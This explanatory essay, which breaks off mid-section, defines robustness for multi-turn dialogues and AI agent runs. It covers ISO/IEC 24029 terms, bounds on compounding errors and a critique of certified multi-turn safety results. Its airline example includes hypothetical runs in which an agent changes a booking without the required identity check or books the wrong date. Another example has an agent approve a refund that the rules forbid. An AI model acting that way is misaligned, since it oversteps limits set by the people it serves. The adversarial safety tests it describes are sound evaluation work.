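# Defining robustness for multi-turn dialogues and AI agent runs

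## Robustness of a single response, and what changes over many steps

Robustness, in engineering, is the ability of a system to keep working properly when conditions differ from those its builders expected. For AI systems, these conditions are mostly inputs, such as a photograph taken in poor light, a question with a spelling mistake or a reading from a worn sensor. Engineers developed the current definitions and tests for neural networks that take one input and return one output, such as an image classifier that labels a picture. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, now hold conversations over many exchanges, and as *agents* they call tools, which are programs that search a database, edit a file or charge a credit card. Each response or action changes what the system has to handle next, and the older definitions don't specify what it means for a whole conversation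 or task to be robust.

### Robustness in the ISO/IEC 24029 series

The closest thing to an agreed vocabulary comes from the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish jointly. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) opened the series with an overview. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network has some property. Part 3, a 2025 draft that the ISO/IEC catalogue still lists as under development, covers statistical methods, which measure behaviour on samples.

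In the overview, ISO/IEC defines robustness as the ability of an AI system to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". No system does that, but Part 2 makes the definition testable by tying robustness to a *domain*, the set of possible inputs as the developer describes them through attributes. For a face-recognition camera, the attributes might include a face at least 40 pixels wide and 40 high, with more than 70% of it visible. The draft of Part 3 distinguishes difficulties inside the domain from those outside it. For a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany, a cheap microphone is an in-domain difficulty and an Austrian speaker is an out-of-domain one. A claim that a system "is robust" is therefore incomplete without a stated domain and measure of performance.

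ISO/IEC breaks robustness into four properties:

- *Stability* is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. A classifier that returns "car" for a sharp photograph and for a blurred copy of it is stable under that blur.
- *Sensitivity* is the extent to which the output varies when the input changes. It suits networks that return a number, since the developer can set a threshold and check that the number never moves further than that.
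- *Relevance* ranks the inputs by their influence on the output, so that an expert can check whether the wheels, and not the road behind them, led to the label "vehicle". Experts may disagree about an acceptable ranking, and ISO/IEC suggests that they vote.
- *Reachability* describes whether an agent, acting step by step in a given environment, can arrive at a given set of states. The set may contain failures that the agent must avoid, such as a collision between two aircraft, or goals that it must reach.

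Stability and sensitivity both describe how a network's outputs respond to changes in its input, but they differ in which changes ought to matter. According to the 2022 draft of Part 2, a good network ignores noise and responds to information. However, a note in the published ISO/IEC text states that a more sensitive network is less likely to change its outputs when the input change is informative. This contradicts the definition just above the note and is almost certainly an editing mistake.

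### The single-response form

Most robustness tests check a *local* property, one that concerns the surroundings of a single test input. Given a photograph that the network correctly labels as a car, ISO/IEC would have the tester require the label "car" for every rotation of that photograph by up to 5 degrees. Write $f$ for the network, $x$ for the original input and $N(x)$ for the set of perturbed inputs near $x$. The requirement is then

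$$\text{for every } x' \in N(x):\quad f(x') = f(x).$$

In ISO/IEC's introductory case, $N(x)$ contains every image that differs from $x$ in one pixel. For a given network and image, either some variant changes the label or none does, but checking them all is impractical. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, and each can take about 16.8 million colours, so it has some 840 billion one-pixel variants. Part 2 therefore turns to formal methods, which represent the network as a mathematical function and return a proof that the property holds (here, that the label never changes), a counterexample, or no conclusion.

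A *global* property has to hold for all possible inputs and is hard to state sensibly. Suppose a developer required that changing one pixel never change the label of any image. Changing one pixel at a time can turn any image into any other, so only a network that gives every image the same label would pass. Sensible global properties need inputs with a meaning of their own. In aircraft collision avoidance, the inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, and the developer can say which values are valid and what the network must do for them. A single pixel has no such meaning, so developers more often verify local properties, although the guarantee then covers only the chosen photograph and its neighbours.

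Using the formula to judge robustness requires knowing independently that the changes in $N(x)$ don't alter the right answer and that $f(x)$ was right to begin with. A network that labels a car "boat" at every angle satisfies the formula. ISO/IEC addresses this by starting from a correctly classified image and by making a stability criterion depend on prior information about the expected output, which the developer may already know or obtain from a simulation.

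When exact equality is too strict, the tester can use one of two looser conditions. If the network returns a number, the tester can require $|f(x') - f(x)| \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable change in the output. If an input can have several good answers, the tester can require $f(x') \in A(x)$, where $A(x)$ is the set of acceptable outputs for the original input.

All of this still works when the input is text. The draft of Part 3 describes tests that swap neighbouring characters in a sentence, or add a random web address at the end of a social-media post, and check that a classifier's output stays the same. The tests work because the classifier has only a few labels to choose from. Problems arise when the output is text. A customer who asks whether a fare is refundable can get a correct reply in thousands of wordings, so requiring identical outputs rejects harmless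 variation, and nobody can write out $A(x)$. The neighbourhood is also a problem, because distance between strings is a poor guide to distance between meanings. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the pair "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", which share one word and ask for the same thing. Deleting "not" from an instruction, however, is a tiny edit that reverses its meaning.

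A further difficulty is that language models can produce different outputs from the same input. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, a survey of agent testing by Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), therefore separates consistency, which is how far results agree when the same task is run repeatedly, from robustness, which is how far they hold up when the input or the environment changes. If an answer changes after a rewording, the cause may be the rewording or ordinary variation, and a tester cannot tell which from one pair of outputs.

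### Histories, actions and trajectories

For example, an airline's customer-service agent might help a customer who holds a seat on 12 June and wants to travel on 13 June instead. Under the airline's rules, the agent must verify the customer's identity before it makes any change, and the customer pays a $50 change fee once. The agent can message the customer and call tools that check an identity, list flights and change a booking.

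One action of the system, either a message to the user or a tool call, is a *step*. Number the steps $t = 1, 2, \dots, T$, so that $T$ is the number of steps in the run. Four things then matter at each step:

- $h_t$, the history: everything the model has in front of it, including its instructions, the messages so far, its earlier tool calls and the replies to them;
- $a_t$, the action that the model produces from that history;
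- $o_t$, what comes back, which is a tool reply or the customer's next message;
- $s_t$, the state of the environment before the action, here the airline's records of bookings and payments.

The action and the reply join the history, so $h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_t)$, and the action may move the environment to a new state $s_{t+1}$. A *trajectory*, or run, is the record of every message, tool call, tool reply and state in one execution. The *final state* is the state of the environment when the run ends.

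Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, use nearly the same scheme, borrowed from reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good actions), but treat the history as part of a single state. That is convenient for training, but for judging robustness it is better to keep the history separate from the rest of the state, because they can differ. For example, the history may contain the agent's message that the seat is now on 13 June while the airline's records have it on the 14th.

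Suppose the customer writes, "Please move my flight from 12 June to 13 June", and gives a booking code and date of birth. The agent verifies the customer's identity, looks up flights, quotes the fee, gets consent, changes the booking and confirms the change. Those are six steps, so $T = 6$, but they take only three *turns*, where a turn is one exchange between user and system. The agent checks the identity, searches for flights and quotes the fee in the first turn, asks for consent in the second, and changes the booking and confirms it in the third. This is the *reference run*, the unperturbed run that a tester compares others against.

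A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to the instruction, a later user message, a tool reply or the environment that should not change what counts as success. Rewording a customer's request is a perturbation, but changing the date in it from 13 June to 20 June makes it a new task.

### What the loop changes

When a classifier mislabels one photograph, the error does not affect the next one, but an agent's outputs become part of its later inputs. The action $a_t$ stays in the history, and any changes it made to the bookings persist. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that works from an outdated policy document and approves a refund that current rules prohibit. In a question-answering test, the outdated document would lead to one wrong sentence, whereas here it leads to a transaction that nobody can reverse.

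Wang and colleagues report a contrast that supports the same conclusion. According to earlier work they cite, pruning a network (deleting part of it to reduce the computation it needs) or rounding its weights does little harm on single-turn tasks such as answering questions. But when they removed 20% of the channels in the feed-forward layers of an agent trained by reinforcement learning, its performance on WebShop, a simulated online shop, nearly collapsed. They attribute this to the way one wrong action early in a long task can derail everything after it. The result needs some caution as evidence about robustness to changes in input, because they changed the network itself. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of acting over many steps, since WebShop requires actions in a strict format and a slightly damaged model may fail on format alone.

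The loop also allows perturbations to enter at many points, because an agent receives new input after almost every action, whereas a classifier has only one input. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) separates user noise, such as vague or shifting requests and clarifications, from execution noise, where tools return incomplete, outdated or wrong results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* divides perturbations into infrastructure faults such as timeouts, harmless changes in the environment such as a new date format, and rewordings of the instruction. Even a new date format can cause serious problems for the airline agent. If the flight search starts to return 06/07 instead of 7 June, the problem enters at step 2, even though the customer's request hasn't changed.

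Xu and colleagues group the entry points by what the agent reads: the user's words, the procedures it must follow, the context it carries over from earlier interaction, and the descriptions of its tools. At each entry point they remove information, add irrelevant information or insert something false, which makes twelve families of perturbation. They ran ten models on 25 tasks from each of two agent benchmarks, APEX-Agents (professional work in banking, consulting and law) and Toolathlon (work across software applications). The perturbations lowered every model's score on both benchmarks, and the average fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. In the five models with a full breakdown, changes to procedures hurt most on APEX-Agents and changes to the user's words hurt most on Toolathlon. With 25 tasks per benchmark, this ordering may not hold in a larger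 test, but it seems safe to conclude that testing only reworded instructions would have missed the chief weakness on APEX-Agents.

Perturbations are also harder to detect at some entry points than at others. In a case study of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, Xu and colleagues found that rewriting a tool's description reduced success roughly four times as much as adding or removing a tool did. A tool with a false description still runs without raising an error, so there is no sign in the history that the agent has misunderstood the tool.

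The third effect of the loop is that comparing two runs step by step stops being a fair test. In the single-response form, $x$ and $x'$ are close together by construction, so it is fair to ask for matching outputs. But if two runs differ in one action at step 2, then from step 3 on the model works from two different histories, perhaps with different bookings, and the difference between them is no longer just the small change the tester chose. If one agent is correcting a mistake at its sixth step while the other is saying goodbye, the difference between those actions is not evidence about robustness, because each may be the right response to its own history.

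Sometimes the runs should diverge. When Xu and colleagues delete a fact that the task needs, the agent must ask for it before a simulated user supplies it. In one of their cases, a corporate acquisition, the deleted fact is a valuation figure for the buying company. The right answer is still $5,871.6 million, but to reach it without guessing, the agent has to ask a question that it had no reason to ask in the original run.

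Reachability is the only one of the four ISO/IEC properties designed for runs of many steps. According to ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3, a stability test treats each input as independent, whereas a reachability test uses a coherent sequence that represents an agent's actions over time. A reachability test also needs a set of starting states and a model of the environment that describes how each action affects the next state. The result is whether the agent can reach the given states if the environment is deterministic, or the probability that it reaches them if the environment is random.

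The concept carries over to language-model agents better than the methods do. No one has an exact model of a human customer, and ISO/IEC would limit statistical tests of sequences to systems whose output space is small enough. Proof has a more fundamental limit. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2022) showed that checking reachability is undecidable once the environment can respond in more than one way, even for agents built from simple feed-forward networks. This means that no algorithm gives the correct answer for every such system, however long it runs.

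### Who decides what is correct

An *oracle*, a term from software testing, is any procedure that decides whether an observed behaviour is correct, such as an answer key, a formula, a second program or a person. The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of testing a system when no such procedure is available or practical to use. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes it as the challenge of telling the desired behaviour for a given input from behaviour that may be incorrect, and notes that a human has to judge when there is no automated oracle.

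For a classifier, local stability makes it possible to test without an oracle (a source of correct answers). The tester need not know what is in a new photograph, only that rotating it does not change the content, and can then compare the labels given before and after the rotation. Software testers call this metamorphic testing, and the draft of Part 3 notes that it works without annotated data. The method depends on the rule that the outputs should match. When two good runs may differ in their steps, a mismatch between them is not by itself evidence of a failure, so the tester needs an oracle again.

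Agent tests produce too many runs for a research team to read them all. Ten models with 300 perturbed runs on each of two benchmarks make 6,000 runs, each with its own sequence of messages and tool calls. Xu and colleagues used the benchmarks' own graders, which check the final answer or the state of the environment and ignore the order of the actions. An oracle that checked other parts of the record could reach a different conclusion about the same run.

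### One booking change, five runs

In the airline example, the customer could word the request differently: "I'm booked on the 12th of June. Could I fly a day later?" The goal, the airline's two rules, the tools and the database stay the same. Five runs might follow.

| Run | Steps in order | $T$ | Booking at the end | Fee paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | verify, look up flights, quote fee, get consent, change, confirm | 6 | 13 June | $50 |
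| A | verify, look up flights, quote fee, get consent, change, confirm | 6 | 13 June | $50 |
| B | look up flights, verify, quote fee, get consent, change, confirm | 6 | 13 June | $50 |
| C | look up flights, quote fee, get consent, change, confirm | 5 | 13 June | $50 |
| D | verify, look up flights, quote fee, get consent, change to 14 June, change to 13 June, confirm | 7 | 13 June | $50 |
| E | verify, look up flights, quote fee, get consent, change to 14 June, confirm | 6 | 14 June | $50 |

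Run A follows the same steps as the reference run, though its messages may be worded differently. In run B, the agent searches for flights before it checks the customer's identity, which the airline's rules allow because a search changes nothing. In run C, the agent never checks the customer's identity. In run D, the agent books the wrong date, the 14th, notices the mistake in the tool's reply and corrects it with a second call, at no extra charge from the airline. Run E has the same kinds of steps as the reference run in the same order, but its change call contains the wrong date, and the booking stays on that date.

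Because a language model's output varies between repetitions, one agent could produce all five runs from the same reworded message. Runs B and C both start with a flight search and diverge at step 2, where the agent checks the customer's identity in one run and goes straight to the fee in the other. Runs D and E match through step 5, including the wrong date, and diverge at step 6, which is a correction in one run and a confirmation in the other.

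## Defining robustness at each step and combining the steps

The most direct way to extend the single-response definition is to apply it at each step. The history $h_t$ replaces the input, the action $a_t$ replaces the output, and $A(h_t)$ is the set of actions acceptable after that history. A run is good if $a_t$ belongs to $A(h_t)$ at every step from 1 to $T$, and a system is robust if its runs stay good when a tester perturbs the messages and tool replies in its histories.

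The main argument for this definition is that methods for testing and proving this kind of robustness already exist. A tester can freeze the airline agent's reference run just before the booking change, reword the customer's request, and ask the model for its next action a hundred times. This ordinary single-input test needs neither a simulated customer nor a working database. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) also list several methods that certify a model's handling of one prompt under limited edits, and then try to extend them to conversations.

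A failed step also gives the developer something to fix. In run E, the wrong date enters at step 5, so the developer knows which call to examine and which history led to it. A per-step figure can also be extended to runs longer than any tested, if there is a sound way to combine the steps.

But testing a single step can take many runs. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) studies how many re-runs it takes to certify the best action when an agent restarts from a saved point after a failure. In simulations where the best action led by 40 percentage points, 128 re-runs per action certified it 97.9% of the time. With a lead of 6 points, even 512 re-runs succeeded less than 0.1% of the time, and real leads are usually between 5 and 10 points. Showing that one action is acceptable is easier than ranking several, but it could still take many re-runs.

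### The product bound

Suppose that the agent's next action is acceptable with probability at least $p$ after every history in which its earlier actions were acceptable. Let $G_t$ be the event that the action at step $t$ is acceptable. The probability that the whole run is good is the probability of $G_1$, times the probability of $G_2$ given $G_1$, and so on. Each factor is at least $p$, so

$$\Pr(G_1,\dots,G_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(G_t\mid G_1,\dots,G_{t-1})\ \ge\ p^T.$$

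This bound falls quickly as the number of steps grows. With $p = 0.95$ it is about 0.60 at 10 steps, 0.36 at 20 and 0.08 at 50, and it stays above 0.9 for only two steps. With $p = 0.99$ it drops below one half at step 69. A developer who relies only on this bound and wants 90% of 20-step runs to be good needs a $p$ of about 0.995.

The bound doesn't require the steps to be independent, because every factor in the product is already conditional on the past. Dependence is a problem for estimating $p$, though. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that each step of an agent run depends on the context before it, which breaks the independence that many sampling guarantees need. The paper adds that developers must re-estimate such probabilities whenever they replace the model.

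The bound requires $p$ to hold after every such history, not just on average. If one run in 20 fails only at step 1, another one in 20 fails only at step 2, and so on up to step 20, then each step is acceptable in 95% of runs, but no run is good from start to finish. If the failures all fell in the same runs instead, 95% of runs would be good. The product bound's figure of 0.36 lies between these two extremes.

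Without any assumption about how failures cluster, the strongest guarantee an average error rate gives is the union bound. The chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the chances at each step. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on multi-turn safety, uses this bound and distinguishes the mean failure rate per turn from the failure rate per conversation. With an average error of 0.01 per step and $T = 20$, the union bound guarantees that at least 80% of runs are good. If the error is at most 0.01 after every history, the product bound guarantees about 82%. The two bounds are close at this error rate, but at 0.05 the union bound guarantees nothing.

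Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, face the same difficulty in setting an upper limit on the chance that an agent completes a dangerous task when it has failed every test of the task's separate milestones. Each test starts from a prepared state. Their bound holds only if the success rate in the tests also caps the agent's success rate after every possible history, and they acknowledge that the tests can't check this. To show why an average success rate isn't enough, they imagine a hidden coin toss that decides whether every attempt in a campaign succeeds. If the coin favours the agent 10% of the time, tests of each milestone in fresh campaigns show a 10% success rate. Multiplying gives 1% for two milestones, but the true chance is 10% because the same toss decides both.

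They also show that the guarantee depends heavily on how much progress a failure undoes. With four milestones and ten failed tests at each, they can certify a completion probability of at most 1% for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start. If the agent keeps the milestones it has already passed, they can certify that bound for only 10 attempts from the same test results.

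### Errors that lead to more errors

The product bound counts a run as bad from its first error, even if the run later recovers. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) instead adds up the loss that errors cause, where each step's loss is between 0 and 1. The paper studies imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions. Here $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the learner departs from the expert, averaged over the situations the *expert* gets into. A tester who freezes histories from reference runs measures almost the same thing, because those histories come from runs that went well.

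A learner with this error rate may cost up to $T^2\varepsilon$ more than the expert. Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same situations as the expert. Write $\varepsilon_t$ for its error rate at step $t$ in those situations, so that the $\varepsilon_t$ add up to $T\varepsilon$. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After it, the learner may be somewhere that the expert never went, and in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong, at a cost of at most $T$. Adding over all the steps gives

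$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\cdot T = T^2\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 20$, that is 4 bad steps out of 20. The learner reaches this figure if it errs at step 1 in 20% of runs, never recovers, and makes no mistakes in the other runs. If the risk is 1% at every step and the learner never recovers from a mistake, the expected number of bad steps is about 2. If a mistake did not affect later steps, the expected number would be 0.2.

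Ross and colleagues also prove a bound that grows only in proportion to $T$. Suppose the learner's error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the situations it gets into itself, and one mistake adds at most $u$ to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If the learner acts for the first few steps and then hands over to the expert, moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the learner errs at that step, and then by at most $u$. Starting with the expert acting throughout, $T$ such moves leave the learner acting alone, so the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$.

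In the airline example, $u$ would be 2 if a wrong date leads to one wasted call and one correcting call, so the bound is 0.4 bad steps for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 20$. If the last seat on 13 June sells while the booking is on the 14th, no later action can repair the mistake. Then $u$ may be as large as 20, which brings the bound back to 4.

The linear bound depends on where the tester measured the errors as well as on whether the task is recoverable. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives a task in which the expert can recover in a single step, but a system that learned only from the expert's runs can still have a cost of order $T^2\varepsilon$ because its training contained no examples of getting back on course. When recovery takes several steps, a system that also learns from its own mistaken runs has a cost that grows with the number of recovery steps times $T\varepsilon$.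 When recovery is impossible, every method can reach the quadratic cost.

According to *Of Moments and Matching* (2021), if an agent can't recover from mistakes in a task, the error rate would have to shrink in proportion to $1/T$ to keep the cost linear in the number of steps, $T$. In the 20-step example, that means lowering it from 1% to 0.05%. These theorems only describe how much recovery matters, and whether language-model agents do recover from their mistakes has to be measured.

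### Certified robustness over several turns

Liu and colleagues try to prove a lower limit on safety for a whole conversation, and they describe their framework as the first to do so. In their formulas, $T$ counts turns. A separate program, an *encoder*, converts the conversation so far into a list of numbers, the state $s_t$. Each state counts as safe or unsafe, and the *margin* of a safe state is its distance from the nearest unsafe one.

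They model the conversation as a *state-adversarial decision process*. A decision process moves from state to state as a system acts, and an adversary interferes along the way. In the original version, from reinforcement learning, the adversary distorts what the system observes but leaves the true state alone. In a conversation, the distorted message becomes part of the history, so it changes the state as well. At each turn, the adversary sees the current state and chooses a message that differs from a reference message by at most a few characters. The certified robustness over $T$ turns is

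$$\rho_T=\inf_{\nu}\ \Pr(s_1,\dots,s_T\ \text{are all safe}\mid s_0),$$

where $\nu$ is the adversary's strategy and "inf" means the lowest value that any allowed strategy can produce. This is a worst case over adversaries, but still a probability, because the model's replies vary. If $p$ is the worst-case chance of staying safe for one more turn, over all safe states and allowed messages, then $\rho_T \ge p^T$ by the same argument as before.

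If we know only $p$, we can't guarantee robustness better than $p^T$ over $T$ turns. Liu and colleagues prove this with a memoryless system that draws a new state at random each turn. The state is safe with probability $p$, whatever the adversary does, so the system's certified robustness is exactly $p^T$. They conclude that a better guarantee requires their structural assumptions, but the proof shows only that it requires some information about the system beyond $p$.

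Their bounds also shrink exponentially with $T$, but from a higher per-turn value. Avoiding exponential decay would require a decreasing *hazard*, the probability that a run fails at a given step if it hasn't failed before.

Liu and colleagues' first improvement uses *modes*, which are clusters of similar conversation states. Staying within a mode may be much safer than moving between modes, so they bound the two kinds of turn separately and multiply the bounds. In their example, a 20-turn conversation changes mode three times. Each turn within a mode is safe with probability at least 0.98, and each turn that changes mode is safe with probability at least 0.7. The resulting bound is $0.98^{17} \times 0.7^3 \approx 0.243$, about twice the product bound of $0.9^{20} \approx 0.122$ for $p = 0.9$.

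The numbers in this example are inconsistent. Since $p$ is the worst case over all turns, and a mode change may be only 70% safe, $p$ can't exceed 0.7. The product bound is then at most $0.7^{20}$, which is below 0.001. This makes the mode bound look even better by comparison, but only if the conversation changes mode just three times. An adaptive adversary would look for the weakest turns, which here are the mode changes. If it can force one at every turn, the mode bound also falls to $0.7^{20}$.

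The general theorem allows for this because it takes the lowest value over every possible path through the modes. The limit of three mode changes is an extra assumption in a corollary, and the definition of the adversary doesn't enforce it. The assumption has some basis because changing five characters seldom alters the subject of a conversation, and the reference messages might therefore largely determine the modes. But Liu and colleagues don't prove any limit on the number of mode changes. They also found their modes by clustering safe conversations, which they acknowledge may not cover the states an adversary reaches.

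A developer also cannot avoid the problem by claiming that 0.98 holds for every allowed message, because then $p$ would be at least 0.98, the ordinary product bound would be $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$, and modes would be unnecessary. Modes help only when some allowed messages are more dangerous than the rest, and then the proof needs a limit on how often the adversary can send those messages.

### Does persistence improve the bound?

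The other improvement is *safety persistence*. A system has it with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ if, from every safe state and against every allowed adversary, there is a probability of at least $\beta$ that the next state is safe and keeps at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the margin. Liu and colleagues show that $\rho_T \ge \beta^T$, which they say improves on $p^T$ when $\beta$ is greater than $p$.

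That can never happen. Being safe and keeping the margin is at most as likely as being safe. For every safe state $s$ and allowed message $u$,

$$\beta\ \le\ \Pr(\text{safe and margin kept}\mid s,u)\ \le\ \Pr(\text{safe}\mid s,u).$$

The minimum of the right-hand side is $p$, so $\beta \le p$. The theorem is correct, but its bound is never better than the product bound. Their example, in which $\beta = 0.98$ allows five turns where $p = 0.9$ allows one, is impossible because $\beta$ would exceed $p$.

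The reported advantage comes from estimation. For the open model LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the paper reports a $\beta$ of 0.79 and a $p$ of 0.78. To estimate $\beta$, Liu and colleagues sample 100 state-message pairs in each mode and set $\alpha$ so that about 95% of the safe results count as keeping enough margin. Within one sample, the estimated $\beta$ therefore has to be lower than the fraction of safe results. It can exceed $p$ only because the two figures come from different samples or methods, and a difference of 0.01 is well within the noise for samples of this size.

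The idea could probably be repaired. States close to the unsafe region are likely to be the dangerous ones, and $p$ includes them even if the conversation starts far away. The proof of the persistence theorem shows that, as long as persistence has held at every turn, the margin after $t$ turns is at least $(1-\alpha)^t$ times the starting margin, but uses this only to show that some margin is left. A better bound would take the worst case only over states with at least that much margin, since the conversation can't yet have reached the others. It would need a small $\alpha$, because with $\alpha = 0.2$ only about 1% of the margin is certain to remain after 20 turns.

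The formula that combines modes with persistence has a related fault. According to the paper's proof, it equals the mode bound multiplied by $\beta$ once for every mode change, so it can't be higher than the mode bound. But for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the paper reports values above the mode bound at every length, such as 0.36 against 0.34 at five turns and 0.13 against 0.11 at ten.

### Results on six models

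Liu and colleagues tested six models on 150 harmful requests, with up to five character edits per message. They classified each reply as safe or unsafe using a list of refusal phrases and unsafe keywords. They ran 100 trials at each length and recorded how often every turn stayed safe. The table gives their results for random character edits.

| Model | Product bound, 5 turns | Reported bound, 5 turns | Observed, 5 turns | Product bound, 10 turns | Reported bound, 10 turns | Observed, 10 turns |
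|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.55 | 88% | 0.20 | 0.32 | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 0.51 | 85% | 0.18 | 0.28 | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.44 | 76% | 0.12 | 0.22 | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.33 | 0.40 | 72% | 0.11 | 0.18 | 56% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 0.29 | 0.36 | 66% | 0.08 | 0.13 | 49% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.22 | 0.28 | 58% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 40% |

Observed safety is above the reported bound in every case, which Liu and colleagues take as confirmation. This is weak confirmation because the bound is supposed to hold against the worst allowed edits, and random edits are a mild test of that. The bounds themselves also rest on random edits. Liu and colleagues estimate the safety of a mode as the fraction of safe replies to 100 altered prompts, which is an average, but they define it as a minimum. The figures are better read as estimates of safety under random typing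 errors than as certificates.

Some of the reported precision is also doubtful. The paper puts the margin of error at 5 percentage points or less, but for 100 trials and a success rate near 50% it is about 10. A sample of 100 also can't support a strong claim about a long conversation. If all 100 replies are safe, the 95% lower limit on the per-turn probability of a safe reply is about 0.97, which gives a lower limit of only 0.55 for all replies being safe over 20 turns.

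Dividing conversations into more modes didn't raise the bound either. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat at five turns, the bound was 0.39 with two modes, 0.36 with four and 0.25 with eight. The model's observed safety rate may be more informative. It fell from 66% at five turns to 49% at ten, 38% at 15 and 30% at 20. On average, about 8% of the conversations that were still safe failed at each of the first five turns, compared with under 5% at each turn between 15 and 20. A falling failure rate would be good for long conversations, but it may only mean that the most fragile requests fail early. With 100 trials per length, part of the decline in the failure rate could also be chance.

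### Certificates for whole episodes

A certificate can also cover the complete run directly. In reinforcement learning, the older method was to prove that the system's action stays the same at every step. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this proof becomes useless for the total reward if it fails at a single step. In the video game Pong, for example, the paddle's movements matter when the ball is approaching but hardly matter when it is moving away. A certificate for the final score can allow the unimportant actions to change.

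Their method adds random noise to everything the system observes. The adversary may also shift the observations, and may adapt to what has happened so far, but the combined size of its shifts over the episode can't exceed a budget $B$. Suppose that, without an adversary, the noisy system reaches some goal with probability $q$. Then with any such adversary the probability is at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

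where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The proof shows that, for the worst possible system and environment, an adaptive adversary gains nothing over one that spends its whole budget on the first observation.

With $q = 0.95$, the guarantee is 0.87 when $B$ is half of $\sigma$ and 0.74 when they are equal. The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula, but it matters if the adversary can shift every observation by a fixed amount $b$, because the total $B$ is then $b\sqrt{T}$. With $b$ at a tenth of $\sigma$, the guarantee is 0.74 for 100 steps and 0.36 for 400.

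Kumar and colleagues tested the method on four simple control tasks and games, using 10,000 episodes to estimate the reward. On Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) and a one-round version of Pong, the noisy system's guaranteed performance against any adversary was better than an unprotected system's observed performance under one practical attack. On a full game of Pong, the certificates did not scale with the length of the game.

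*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that more noise made systems more robust, but that too much reduced their reward. The method suits numerical observations, such as positions and pixels. The noise and the adversary's budget have no obvious equivalent for an airline customer's messages, where a short edit can reverse the meaning.

The other approach is to run many complete episodes and count the failures. *CORE-RL* (2026) does this for systems that a tester can observe only from outside. It resets the simulator before each episode so that the episodes are independent, and computes an exact confidence interval for the failure probability. *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to dialogue. It links similar questions in a network, samples conversations that follow the links, and gives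 a confidence interval for the probability of a catastrophic reply.

Neither of these certificates requires combining steps. Both hold only for the distribution the tester sampled from, so they don't cover an adversary who chooses the worst conversation.

Testing whole runs takes hardly more steps than testing steps individually. To certify at 95% confidence that at least 90% of 20-step runs are good, a tester needs 29 whole runs without a failure, or 580 steps. The product bound requires a per-step success rate of just under 0.995 (the 20th root of 0.9), which takes 569 single-step tests without a failure. Those 569 tests are enough only if the tester has already found the most difficult history, or if all histories are equally difficult. Single-step tests have the advantage of showing where any failure occurs.

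### The five booking runs

A tester can apply the per-step definition to the airline runs in two ways. The simpler way requires the same action as the reference run at every step. The other requires each action to be acceptable given the run's own history.

| Run | Same action as the reference run at every step | Acceptable action after every history |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | No, from step 1 | Yes |
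| C | No, from step 1 | No, changes the booking without an identity check at step 4 |
| D | No, from step 5 | No, books the wrong date at step 5 |
| E | No, from step 5 | No, books the wrong date at step 5 and confirms it at step 6 |

Matching against the reference run rejects B for searching before the identity check, which the airline allows. It rejects C at the same step for the same harmless action, so it misses C's real failure three steps later. Judging each action given the history before it avoids both mistakes, but someone then has to decide which actions are acceptable after each history. That is manageable for a booking call, where the date is either right or wrong, but much harder for a message to a customer.

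Run D fails under both versions, although the customer ends up on the right flight and pays the right fee. That verdict is defensible, because the agent wrote a wrong date into a live booking system and someone else could have bought the 13 June seat before the correction. But run E, whose customer has a ticket for the wrong day, also fails under the same definition. Adding up the penalties for errors, as Ross and colleagues do, would distinguish the two runs, because the wrong booking lasts for one step in D and is never corrected in E.

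## Defining robustness as limited divergence between runs

To test robustness this way, a tester makes a small change to the input, runs the system again and measures how far the new run departs from the reference run. The system counts as robust if the departure stays in proportion to the change. This extends ISO/IEC's idea of stability from single outputs to sequences. The tester doesn't have to decide which actions are acceptable after each history or which run is right.

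### Proportional change in finite-state machines

The exact version of this idea comes from the theory of *finite-state transducers*. These are simple machines, such as encoders and spell checkers, that read a string of symbols, move between a fixed number of internal states and write another string. Henzinger, Otop and Samanta (2014), in *Lipschitz Robustness of Finite-state Transducers*, call a transducer $f$ *K-robust* if

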